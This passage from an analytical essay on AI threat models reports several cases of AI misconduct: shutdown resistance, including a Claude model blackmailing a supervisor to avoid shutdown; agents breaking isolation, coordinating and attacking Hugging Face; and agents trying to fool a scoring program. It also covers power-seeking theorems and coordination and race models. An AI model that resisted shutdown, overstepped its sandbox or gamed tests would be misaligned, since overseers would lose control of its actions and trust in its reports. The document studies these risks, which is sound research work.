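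The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that if we define power as the ability to achieve one's own ends, then the claim that power is useful is trivially true. Tarsney's definition avoids this because it doesn't mention the agent's ends. A harder problem is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. Tarsney therefore also compares sets of different outcomes by size alone. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set (Proposition 3), and strictly more likely if the smaller set, suitably relabelled, fits inside the larger one without touching its edge (Proposition 4).

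Many pairs of options still can't be ranked. In Proposition 5, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for every pair, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four outcomes, for example, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a chance of 1/3. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

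An easily pleased agent gives three of the four outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the fourth outcome and 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 if it raises the chance of a good one, so it rules out the fourth. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 if it raises the chance of the good one, so it raises that chance.

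| What the agent can do | Easily pleased agent | Hard-to-please agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every outcome has a chance of 1/4) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.33 |
| Raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Give any one outcome a chance of 95% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Bring about any outcome for certain | 1 | 1 |

Both options are better for both agents than no influence, so the theorems do predict that the agents would choose either one over it. But neither option gives more power than the other in a sense that would let us predict which one an agent will choose. About nine in ten random agents would rule out an outcome if nine in ten were easily pleased, but only about one in ten would if nine in ten were hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions arbitrarily close to either. To predict the choice, we need to know something about the goals that developers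 produce, and the random utility function was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

The prediction improves if the agent has a chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximiser can do better, so every random agent likes absolute power at least as much as any alternative, and nearly all prefer it to most alternatives. Real agents will never have absolute power, but Tarsney gives a continuity argument of the kind that the 32-step attack lacked in practice. An agent's expected utility changes smoothly with the set of lotteries open to it, so a position close to absolute power is worth almost as much to the agent as absolute power itself.

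In the fourth row of the table, the agent can give any one outcome a 95 per cent chance, with the remaining 5 per cent spread evenly over the other three. This nearly doubles the best result the hard-to-please agent could get from the more modest options. The easily pleased agent still slightly prefers to rule out its one bad outcome, because doing so already gives it everything it wants. Tarsney allows for such cases, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very serious downsides.

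The risk an agent will accept still depends on its goals. Suppose an agent has no influence now, and a failed attempt to gain 95 per cent control leads to an outcome it values at 0. The hard-to-please agent will make the attempt if its chance of success is above about 26 per cent, while the easily pleased agent needs a chance above about 76 per cent.

Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, in which many agents compete, none can hope for anything like absolute power, and pursuing power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting how agents would behave there. His theorems are therefore most informative about systems far more capable than their rivals, which nobody can test safely, and much less informative about the systems we can test.

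Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, and he leaves open whether developers will find it hard to train out unwanted tendencies. But he points out that for a superintelligent agent, even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking would be more than enough reason to worry. That is a reason to be cautious when we don't know what such an agent will do, and it would remain one even if the first such agent turned out to be harmless.

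### What models did when researchers tried to shut them down

Researchers have directly tested how models respond to the prospect of being shut down, though only in artificial settings. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), a Claude 4 model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

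Thorstad cites a study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) as the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

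The rates fell sharply when the instructions addressed shutdown. When told to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted 0 per cent of the time and o3 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

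Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar test on three models in 2025. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared once the researchers explained how to comply, and that the models also complied when told that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied if the shutdown came only after they had finished the task.

The results are evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, since a model with that desire should also resist shutdown after finishing its task, especially when it learns that someone will replace it. But instrumental convergence doesn't require that desire. It implies that a system will resist shutdown only while staying on is useful for its goal, which is roughly what the models did. An instruction to put shutdown first changes the goal, so complying with it doesn't contradict the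 theorems either.

But a much simpler account predicts the same behaviour. The researchers had told the models to solve the problems, so a model that carried on may just have followed the first of two conflicting instructions. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need cases where a model resists shutdown to pursue a goal even though its instructions don't tell it to carry on.

The finding about instructions weakens the argument from counting goals. Goals that favour shutdown may be a tiny share of all possible goals, but their rarity hardly matters if a developer can choose one by writing a sentence. Such instructions don't always work, though. At Grok 4's lowest rate of resistance, a company that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day would see about 20 cases.

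Thorstad thinks these experiments lend little support to fears of catastrophe. None of the models would have caused significant harm by carrying on, Schlatter's group studied only one task, and most of the resistance that remained after a plain instruction not to resist came from one model. All three models that resisted date from 2025 and have since been superseded, so the results could overstate or understate the risk from newer systems.

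A later University of California study, described by Fortune (2026), found that models sometimes act to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may be generally averse to causing perceived harm to other agents. Neither explanation relies on instrumental convergence, and keeping another system running doesn't obviously help a model with its own task. A model might also resist its own shutdown because it imitates human writing, in which case the theorems would have predicted the behaviour correctly but given the wrong explanation for it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory, or record of an agent's actions, into a shutdown test, which could help researchers study more than a single task.

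### Do models fail consistently?

An agent in these theorems pursues the same goal every time. If it has the wrong goal, it fails in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether real models fail like this, using the standard division of error into

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time also has an average squared error of 16, but its answers average 10, so all the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

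Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty didn't fully explain the pattern, because longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. When asked an open-ended question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time.

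Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it.

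Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their study is the best evidence so far against treating current models as expected-utility maximisers on long tasks. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise simply because squared bias has fallen faster than variance. If a model's total error falls from 20 to 5 while the incoherent share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, its squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and its variance from 10 to 4, so the model has become more consistent in absolute terms.

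The tasks also had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified for these tasks. They worry that if an objective were badly specified, systematic error would come to dominate as models became more capable. The theorems are mostly about agents with goals that nobody intended, so the study leaves the most dangerous case largely untested. It also found that averaging several answers reduces variance, but a system acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

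### What would count against the theorems?

Experiments can provide evidence against the claim that the theorems describe trained AI systems, though they cannot refute the mathematics. Krakovna and Kramar's model comes closest to a numerical prediction. With nine suitable states, at least 90 per cent of agents should avoid shutdown in a new situation, even after training that rewarded them for complying in familiar ones. To test this, researchers could train AI systems to comply with shutdown requests in a few settings and then try them in very different ones, including some that appear to be unmonitored. If nearly all of the systems complied, that would be strong evidence against the assumption that their goals are chosen at random.

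A defender could answer that the new settings were not different enough, because the theorem applies only when the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. But if defenders call the situation familiar whenever a model complies, they are using this condition to protect the prediction. Musgrave warned about assumptions that change type under criticism in this way. Researchers should therefore agree before the test on what counts as unfamiliar.

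Instrumental convergence in general makes a weaker prediction about when resistance to shutdown should rise or fall. Resistance should increase with how much shutdown would interfere with a system's goal, and fall when shutdown wouldn't affect that goal. Equal resistance before and after a task is finished would suggest another cause, perhaps imitation. Resistance should also become more common as systems get better at planning over long tasks, unless developers train against it. If it didn't, even without such training, that would count against the idea that ordinary planning leads to self-preservation. A system too incoherent to keep to one goal for a whole task has less use for steps that help only later, such as avoiding shutdown.

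None of the theorems establishes how often a given system will resist shutdown, or how much it will give up to do so. No observation could disprove the claim that some future system will resist, which is the same defect Herley found in security advice. A developer could make a falsifiable claim, such as that its next model will resist in fewer than one in 1,000 runs on a published set of tasks. About 3,000 independent runs without resistance would support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, though only for tasks like those in the set.

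## What changes when coordination is imperfect?

The theorems about power-seeking describe a single agent, but many threat models are about groups, such as a terrorist cell, a thousand AI agents or several rival states. The easiest way to model a group is to treat it as one agent. This assumes perfect coordination, meaning the members want the same thing, share all their information, act without delay and never back out. In the earlier example of the five substations, a half-hour delay in messages was probably enough to stop four of the five teams, even though the teams had the same goal and nobody backed out.

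A group with slightly imperfect coordination does only slightly worse than a perfectly coordinated one in some models, but much worse in others.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which almost perfect communication is no better than none. Two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose between A and B. The right choice is A on some days and B on others.

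| Choices | On an A day | On a B day |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | 2 each |
| They choose differently | −4 for whoever chose B, 0 for the other | −4 for whoever chose B, 0 for the other |

A is the safe action because a player who chooses it never loses anything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, 51 per cent of days are A days and 49 per cent are B days. Only Lizzi learns which kind of day it is. On a B day her computer automatically emails Joanna's, and each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. If messages always arrive, it becomes common knowledge that it is a B day, meaning that both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. They can then make the right choice every day and gain 2 each.

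Now suppose each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent. If Lizzi chooses A on A days, the players can reason as follows.

1. Joanna has received nothing. Either it is an A day, or it is a B day and Lizzi's message got lost, which has a probability of only 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. The odds are about 104 to 1 that it is an A day, so Joanna chooses A.
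2. Lizzi has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost (1 per cent) or Joanna's confirmation did (0.99 × 1 per cent). There is therefore a 50.25 per cent chance that Joanna has received nothing and will choose A. If Lizzi chooses B, she can expect at best 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 4 ≈ −1, so she chooses A.
3. Joanna has received one message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. There is a 50.25 per cent chance that her confirmation got lost, which leaves Lizzi in the position described in step 2, where she chooses A. Joanna therefore chooses A too.

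The argument continues in the same way for any number of messages. On B days, an average of 99 messages arrive before one gets lost, and both players still choose A. This is the only equilibrium in which Lizzi chooses A on A days. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only her own.

Each player now gains 1.02 a day on average instead of 2. More reliable email doesn't raise the gain. If only one message in a million gets lost, about a million arrive on an average B day, but the gain is still 1.02. It jumps to 2 only when the loss rate is exactly zero, so this result is discontinuous, unlike the one for the 32-step attack.

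According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players, and may hold when players can decide whether to communicate. But it depends on the payoffs. If choosing B alone meant losing 1 instead of 4, the chain of reasoning would stop at step 2, because Lizzi could expect to gain about 0.5 from choosing B as long as Joanna chose B whenever she had received a message.

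Rubinstein's result also depends on the endless confirmations. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends one message and Joanna's never replies. The players can then agree that Lizzi will choose B on every B day and Joanna will choose B whenever the message arrives. Lizzi can expect 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 on a B day, and neither player has a reason to break the agreement. A modeller therefore can't infer from Rubinstein's game that attackers with unreliable radios will fail to coordinate.

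### Reasoning less and gaining more

Less rational players can do better at this game. Suppose Lizzi and Joanna ignore the argument above and choose B once their own computers have sent three messages. On B days they both choose B about 95 per cent of the time, and Lizzi chooses it alone about 1 per cent of the time. Each gains an average of about 1.9 on B days, while perfectly rational players in Rubinstein's equilibrium gain nothing. The economist Tomasz Strzalecki showed more generally in 2014 that players who reason only to a limited depth can coordinate on B after enough messages.

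Real people seem to fall somewhere between the two. In an experiment published in 2014, Kyle Thomas and his colleagues offered participants a choice between a sure profit for working alone and a larger one for working with a partner, paid only if the partner made the same choice. More participants took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to everyone than when a messenger had informed both partners. Common knowledge made people more likely to take the risk, as the theory predicts, but some took it without common knowledge.

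Assuming perfect rationality is therefore not always cautious in threat modelling. The assumption fails the monotonicity condition for an upper bound, because a group of perfectly rational attackers might not attack when a group of ordinary ones would.

### Copies of a model that cannot communicate

Copies of an AI model may not need to communicate to coordinate, because they have the same training. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When a model's reward depended on matching another copy of itself, the two gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for pairs of humans.

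The models were much worse than humans at giving different answers. When rewarded for differing, copies of a model still agreed 27 per cent of the time, while humans agreed only 3.5 per cent of the time. At these rates, if ten attackers each had to choose a different target without communicating, about 12 of the 45 possible pairs of copies would choose the same target, compared with one or two pairs of humans. The assumption that copies coordinate perfectly would therefore be more accurate for an attack on one site than for an attack on ten. The weakness is partly correctable, since the models did better when told to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random.

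*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on similar problems. The models often matched or beat humans, but did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option listed, although the researchers had shuffled the order. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) suggests that when isolated copies agree, the likely cause is shared tendencies from training. These tendencies don't depend on what one copy knows about another's knowledge, so they can't unravel as the reasoning in the electronic mail game does.

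Shared habits may not be enough for coordination when the agents' interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation leaves both better off than mutual defection. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that eight of nine models defected almost every time in a single round. When told that the other player was 100 per cent similar to them, six of the nine always cooperated. But GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100 per cent. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so their cooperation depended on what they were told and not on how similar they were.

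Kundu and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents that reason in this way. Suppose each agent believes that if it changes its strategy, every other agent will make the same change with probability *b*. If *n* such agents are in equilibrium with the same strategy, each one's payoff falls short of the best they could get from any shared strategy by at most

*R*(1 − *b*^(*n*−1))

where *R* is the difference between an agent's best and worst possible payoffs. Here near-perfection does approach perfection, because the shortfall goes to zero as *b* approaches 1. For two agents with *b* = 0.99 it is at most 1 per cent of *R*. For 100 agents it could be as much as 63 per cent, so the theorem guarantees little about a large group unless its members are almost identical.

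### Copies of a model that can communicate

Copies of a model often communicate badly when they need to coordinate. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split the information for each of 32 tasks between two copies of a model, let them talk, and compared the pair with a single copy that had all the information. The pairs generally did worse. Of the 11 models tested, the weakest succeeded about half as often in pairs as they did alone, and more capable models lost less. The copies made claims that neither had evidence for, failed to ask for missing facts, didn't combine what they knew, and accepted each other's answers without checking. Instructions aimed at these four faults closed a substantial part of the gap.

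*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports a similar loss for 32 models solving mazes, including some that were very good at mazes on their own. More communication doesn't always fix this. In one maze experiment in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), agents that could send each other unrestricted messages almost never succeeded, although one of the models solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes when it was given the whole maze.

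These tests probably understate what newer systems can do together, since the loss shrinks as models become more capable. They also involve only two agents and short tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group of AI agents worked together without permission. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages, and many of those later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them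 took part in the attack.

The agents' goals overlapped but were not identical. Each agent had its own task, but many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents given those wanted a way to get a passing score anyway. METR saw no sign that agents left the common work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined it, although one agent decided it was malicious and refused to take part.

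Sharing information also spread a mistake. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers that the test's scoring program expected. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the program would also check how they had found the answers. It didn't, so they could have submitted the answers and got perfect scores. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days dealing with a check that did not exist. If they had worked separately, some might have submitted the answers.

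The agents had no central control at first, but some soon became organisers. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents also developed rules about who owned a piece of shared work and when others could veto a change, but these worked unevenly. When an agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another announced a countdown for objections, received none and replaced the file. The first agent later thanked it. Another time, an agent proposed something riskier and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

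Treating silence as consent is a practical way around the problem in the electronic mail game, because nobody waits for endless confirmations, but it causes mistakes when others need longer to reply. Identity was another weak point. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

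METR concluded that the group had reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But the group did not find a general way to fool the scoring program during the period METR studied. METR also could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warned that this might have made the group seem better coordinated than it was.

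A threat model that treated perfect coordination as necessary would have ruled this incident out, and one that assumed the agents would coordinate perfectly would have missed the duplicated work and the failed vetoes. Partial coordination was probably enough because one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others, and an agent that acted alone usually lost little. The same faults could have caused a plan to fail if it required every agent to act at the same moment and any agent that acted alone stood to lose a lot.

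### A race without agreements

Models of competition between companies or states often assume the opposite, that there is no coordination at all. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its system won't cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

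A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe win by a rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 0.5, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by *d* = 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which is then worth about *s* − *d* to the follower. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). To keep the follower from overtaking, the leader needs

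*s* ≤ *d*/*e* = 0.4

so it chooses 0.4, and there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger. They also found, surprisingly, that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the average risks are as follows.

| What the teams know | Risk if the maximum capability is 2 | Risk if the maximum capability is 1 |
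|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 19% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, so in these cases it chooses full safety. Once teams know their own capabilities, a weak team has a reason to take risks, and its rival may respond by taking some too. Learning the rival's capability as well increases the danger in the first column but reduces it in the second, so even in the model, more information doesn't always mean more danger.

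The model also idealises by leaving out agreements between teams. Real companies sometimes coordinate, if weakly. In May 2024, for example, sixteen AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In the model, when the lead is 0.2, an agreement to choose full safety would raise the leader's expected value from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5.

The follower would still be tempted to cheat, since winning with a safety level just below 0.8 is worth about 0.8. But if inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, and the teams then go back to racing without an agreement, cheating is worth about 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*. This is less than the 0.5 the follower gets from keeping the agreement if *q* is above one half. Inspectors who miss almost half of all cheating could therefore reduce the risk from 60 per cent to zero. Information about whether teams are keeping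 their promises makes the race safer, even though information about their capabilities can make it more dangerous.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using deterrence to restrain an AI race between states. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because every state expects this, none should make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like this situation already exists, and they recommend making it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities.

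The threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an "observability problem", because progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. For instance, satellites can photograph data centres but can't detect improvements in algorithms.

Suppose that 10 of 200 large AI projects are bids for dominance. If monitoring detects 90 per cent of these and mistakes 10 per cent of the others for bids, it will raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones. If a state attacked after every alarm, about two thirds of its targets would be harmless projects.

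Other critics doubt that a state would carry out the threat. In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened, whereas one that sabotages an AI project has to act first, on a guess about what the project will achieve, and may start a war.

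Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival gained dominance. Sabotage would certainly stop the rival's project, but has a 30 per cent chance of starting a war in which the state would lose 200. The expected loss from sabotage is 60, so it is worthwhile only if the state is more than 60 per cent sure that the project would otherwise give its rival dominance. In the monitoring example, an alarm is correct only 32 per cent of the time. A rational state wouldn't attack on that evidence, and a rival who knew this would have little to fear. If the share of harmless projects that trigger an alarm fell from 10 to 1 per cent, an alarm would be correct about 83 per cent of the time and the threat could become credible. Deterrence can therefore work without perfect monitoring, but in this example it depends on a moderate difference in accuracy.

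Better monitoring might also show states how close the race is, and in Armstrong's model that knowledge can lead them to cut safety. This calculation leaves out that effect.

The race model and the simplest version of MAIM both treat each competitor as a single agent. They therefore assume perfect coordination within a state or company, even where they assume little or none between rivals. In practice, a government may order a halt while one of its laboratories continues in secret. Rivals would then have to decide whether the government had lied or the laboratory had disobeyed.

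## How should a decision-maker use a model known to be false?

A state that suspects a rival of seeking dominance through AI has to decide how far to trust its threat model, and then act, before it can find out whether the model is right.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula for this. They point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated its probability on the condition that her argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, then

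P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The expert's calculation supplies only P(*X* | *A*), so the decision-maker has to find the other numbers elsewhere.

### Doubting a reassuring model

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The formula gives

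P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the chance of a flaw. If the report had put the risk at one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is far larger, so nobody should treat the figure as a final estimate.

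An earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, ran for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in its safety case. Physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit of two in a billion. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and P(*X* | not *A*) may be very small.

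A second argument helps if it would still hold when the first one fails. Two independent arguments that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing will both fail only one time in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence. Any black holes the collider produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and the danger would already have been apparent from the effects of cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. As with the three analysts of the 32-step attack, additional arguments help less if they share a mistake.

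### Doubting an alarming model

The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose a threat model with idealised attackers puts the chance of a disaster at 90 per cent. A minister gives the model a 5 per cent chance of being sound, and thinks that the risk is 1 per cent if it isn't. Then

P(*X*) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.055.

She should therefore act on a risk of about 5.5 per cent, even though she thinks the model is almost certainly wrong. A colleague who gives the model a 10 per cent chance of being sound gets 9.9 per cent. The estimated risk is almost proportional to P(*A*) here, so disagreements about an alarming model are mostly about the value of P(*A*).

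### What "sound" means for an idealised model

If *A* means that all the model's assumptions are true, P(*A*) is zero for an idealised model. The formula then reduces to P(*X* | not *A*), and the model's prediction has no effect on the result. Ord and colleagues avoid this by asking whether a model is adequate, meaning that it can "predict the relevant system features at the required precision". For an idealised model, *A* therefore has to mean that the model is close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand.

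Evidence can help to settle whether a model is close enough. In the 32-step attack, the model of a perfect attacker gives the chance of success to within five percentage points only if intruders fail at each step less than about once in 625 attempts. If the electricity company only needs to know whether an attack is more likely to succeed than to fail, a failure rate of up to about one in 47 is low enough. After seeing the testers' results, the modeller might think there is a 5 per cent chance that intruders meet the first threshold and a 40 per cent chance that they meet the second. P(*A*) for the same model is then 0.05 or 0.4, depending on what the company needs to know.

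Without such evidence, a decision-maker might start from the record of similar arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the leading journals. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. Retraction rates are a poor guide to idealised models, because journals don't retract papers for openly stated false assumptions.

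"Probing the Improbable" also divides *A* into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculations are correct. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. An idealised model is also usually the main source of doubt. If the theory and the calculations each have a 99 per cent chance of being right and the model has a 5 per cent chance of being close enough, P(*A*) is 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.049, and rechecking the calculations could raise it to at most 0.0495.

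### Deciding without a forecast

A decision-maker often needs to know only whether a probability is above or below some threshold. Suppose the electricity company can buy a safeguard for $50,000. If intruders are close enough to perfect, it will prevent a loss of $1 million. If they are ordinary, it will prevent a loss of $20,000. Let *q* be the probability of the near-perfect case. In thousands of dollars, the safeguard pays on average if

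1,000*q* + 20(1 − *q*) > 50

which is true when *q* is above 30/980, or about 3 per cent.

The company's advisers might give estimates of *q* ranging from 5 to 40 per cent and still all recommend the safeguard. If their estimates ranged from 1 to 10 per cent, it would be worth paying for better evidence, but only to find out whether *q* is above or below 3 per cent.

The threshold depends on the size of the loss, which the models of past threats often got wrong.

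| Loss prevented in the near-perfect case | Probability above which the safeguard pays |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 3% |
| $500,000 | 6% |
| $100,000 | 38% |

If the model's estimate of the loss is twice the true figure, advisers who put *q* at 10 per cent or more can ignore the error. If the estimate is ten times the true figure, most of them will have to change their advice.

Sometimes a decision-maker can calculate how low a risk must be to be acceptable but can't tell whether it is that low. Ord and colleagues calculated such a threshold for the Large Hadron Collider, supposing for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought few people would claim to have any idea what that chance was, and called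 for further analysis.

### Expected loss, worst cases and robustness

The calculation for the safeguard minimises expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Other rules don't need probabilities. Under maximin, for example, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

To compare the rules, suppose next year will bring ordinary intruders, a near-perfect intruder or a severe storm. The company can do nothing, buy the safeguard against intruders, or spend $60,000 on repair crews who would prevent three quarters of the loss from any blackout. The table gives the total cost in thousands of dollars.

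| Option | Ordinary intruders | Near-perfect intruder | Severe storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Safeguard | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Repair crews | 65 | 310 | 160 |

Maximin favours the repair crews, whose worst outcome is 310. If the modeller had considered intruders but not storms, maximin would have favoured the safeguard. Maximin lets a decision-maker avoid arguments about probability, but the choice then depends on which bad cases the modeller thought of.

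Choosing by expected loss can be just as sensitive to assumptions. If the near-perfect intruder and the storm each have a probability of 5 per cent, the safeguard is the best choice, with an expected loss of 70 compared with 82 for the crews. If the storm's probability rises to 10 per cent, the crews are slightly better, at 87 compared with 90.

Robust decision making is designed for cases where people cannot agree on such probabilities. Its developers, Lempert, Popper and Bankes, ask in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) which actions today will serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring. The method grew partly out of Bankes's efforts, as Lempert and Popper recall, to work out how imperfect computer models could inform policy, particularly about future wars.

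An analyst using the method runs a model many times under different sets of assumptions, without treating any one set as the best estimate. Lempert (2015) recommends looking for strategies that are robust rather than optimal, and that people can adapt as they learn more. A robust strategy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in every plausible future. The repair crews cost at most 260 more than the best option in any future, compared with 290 for the safeguard and 950 for doing nothing.

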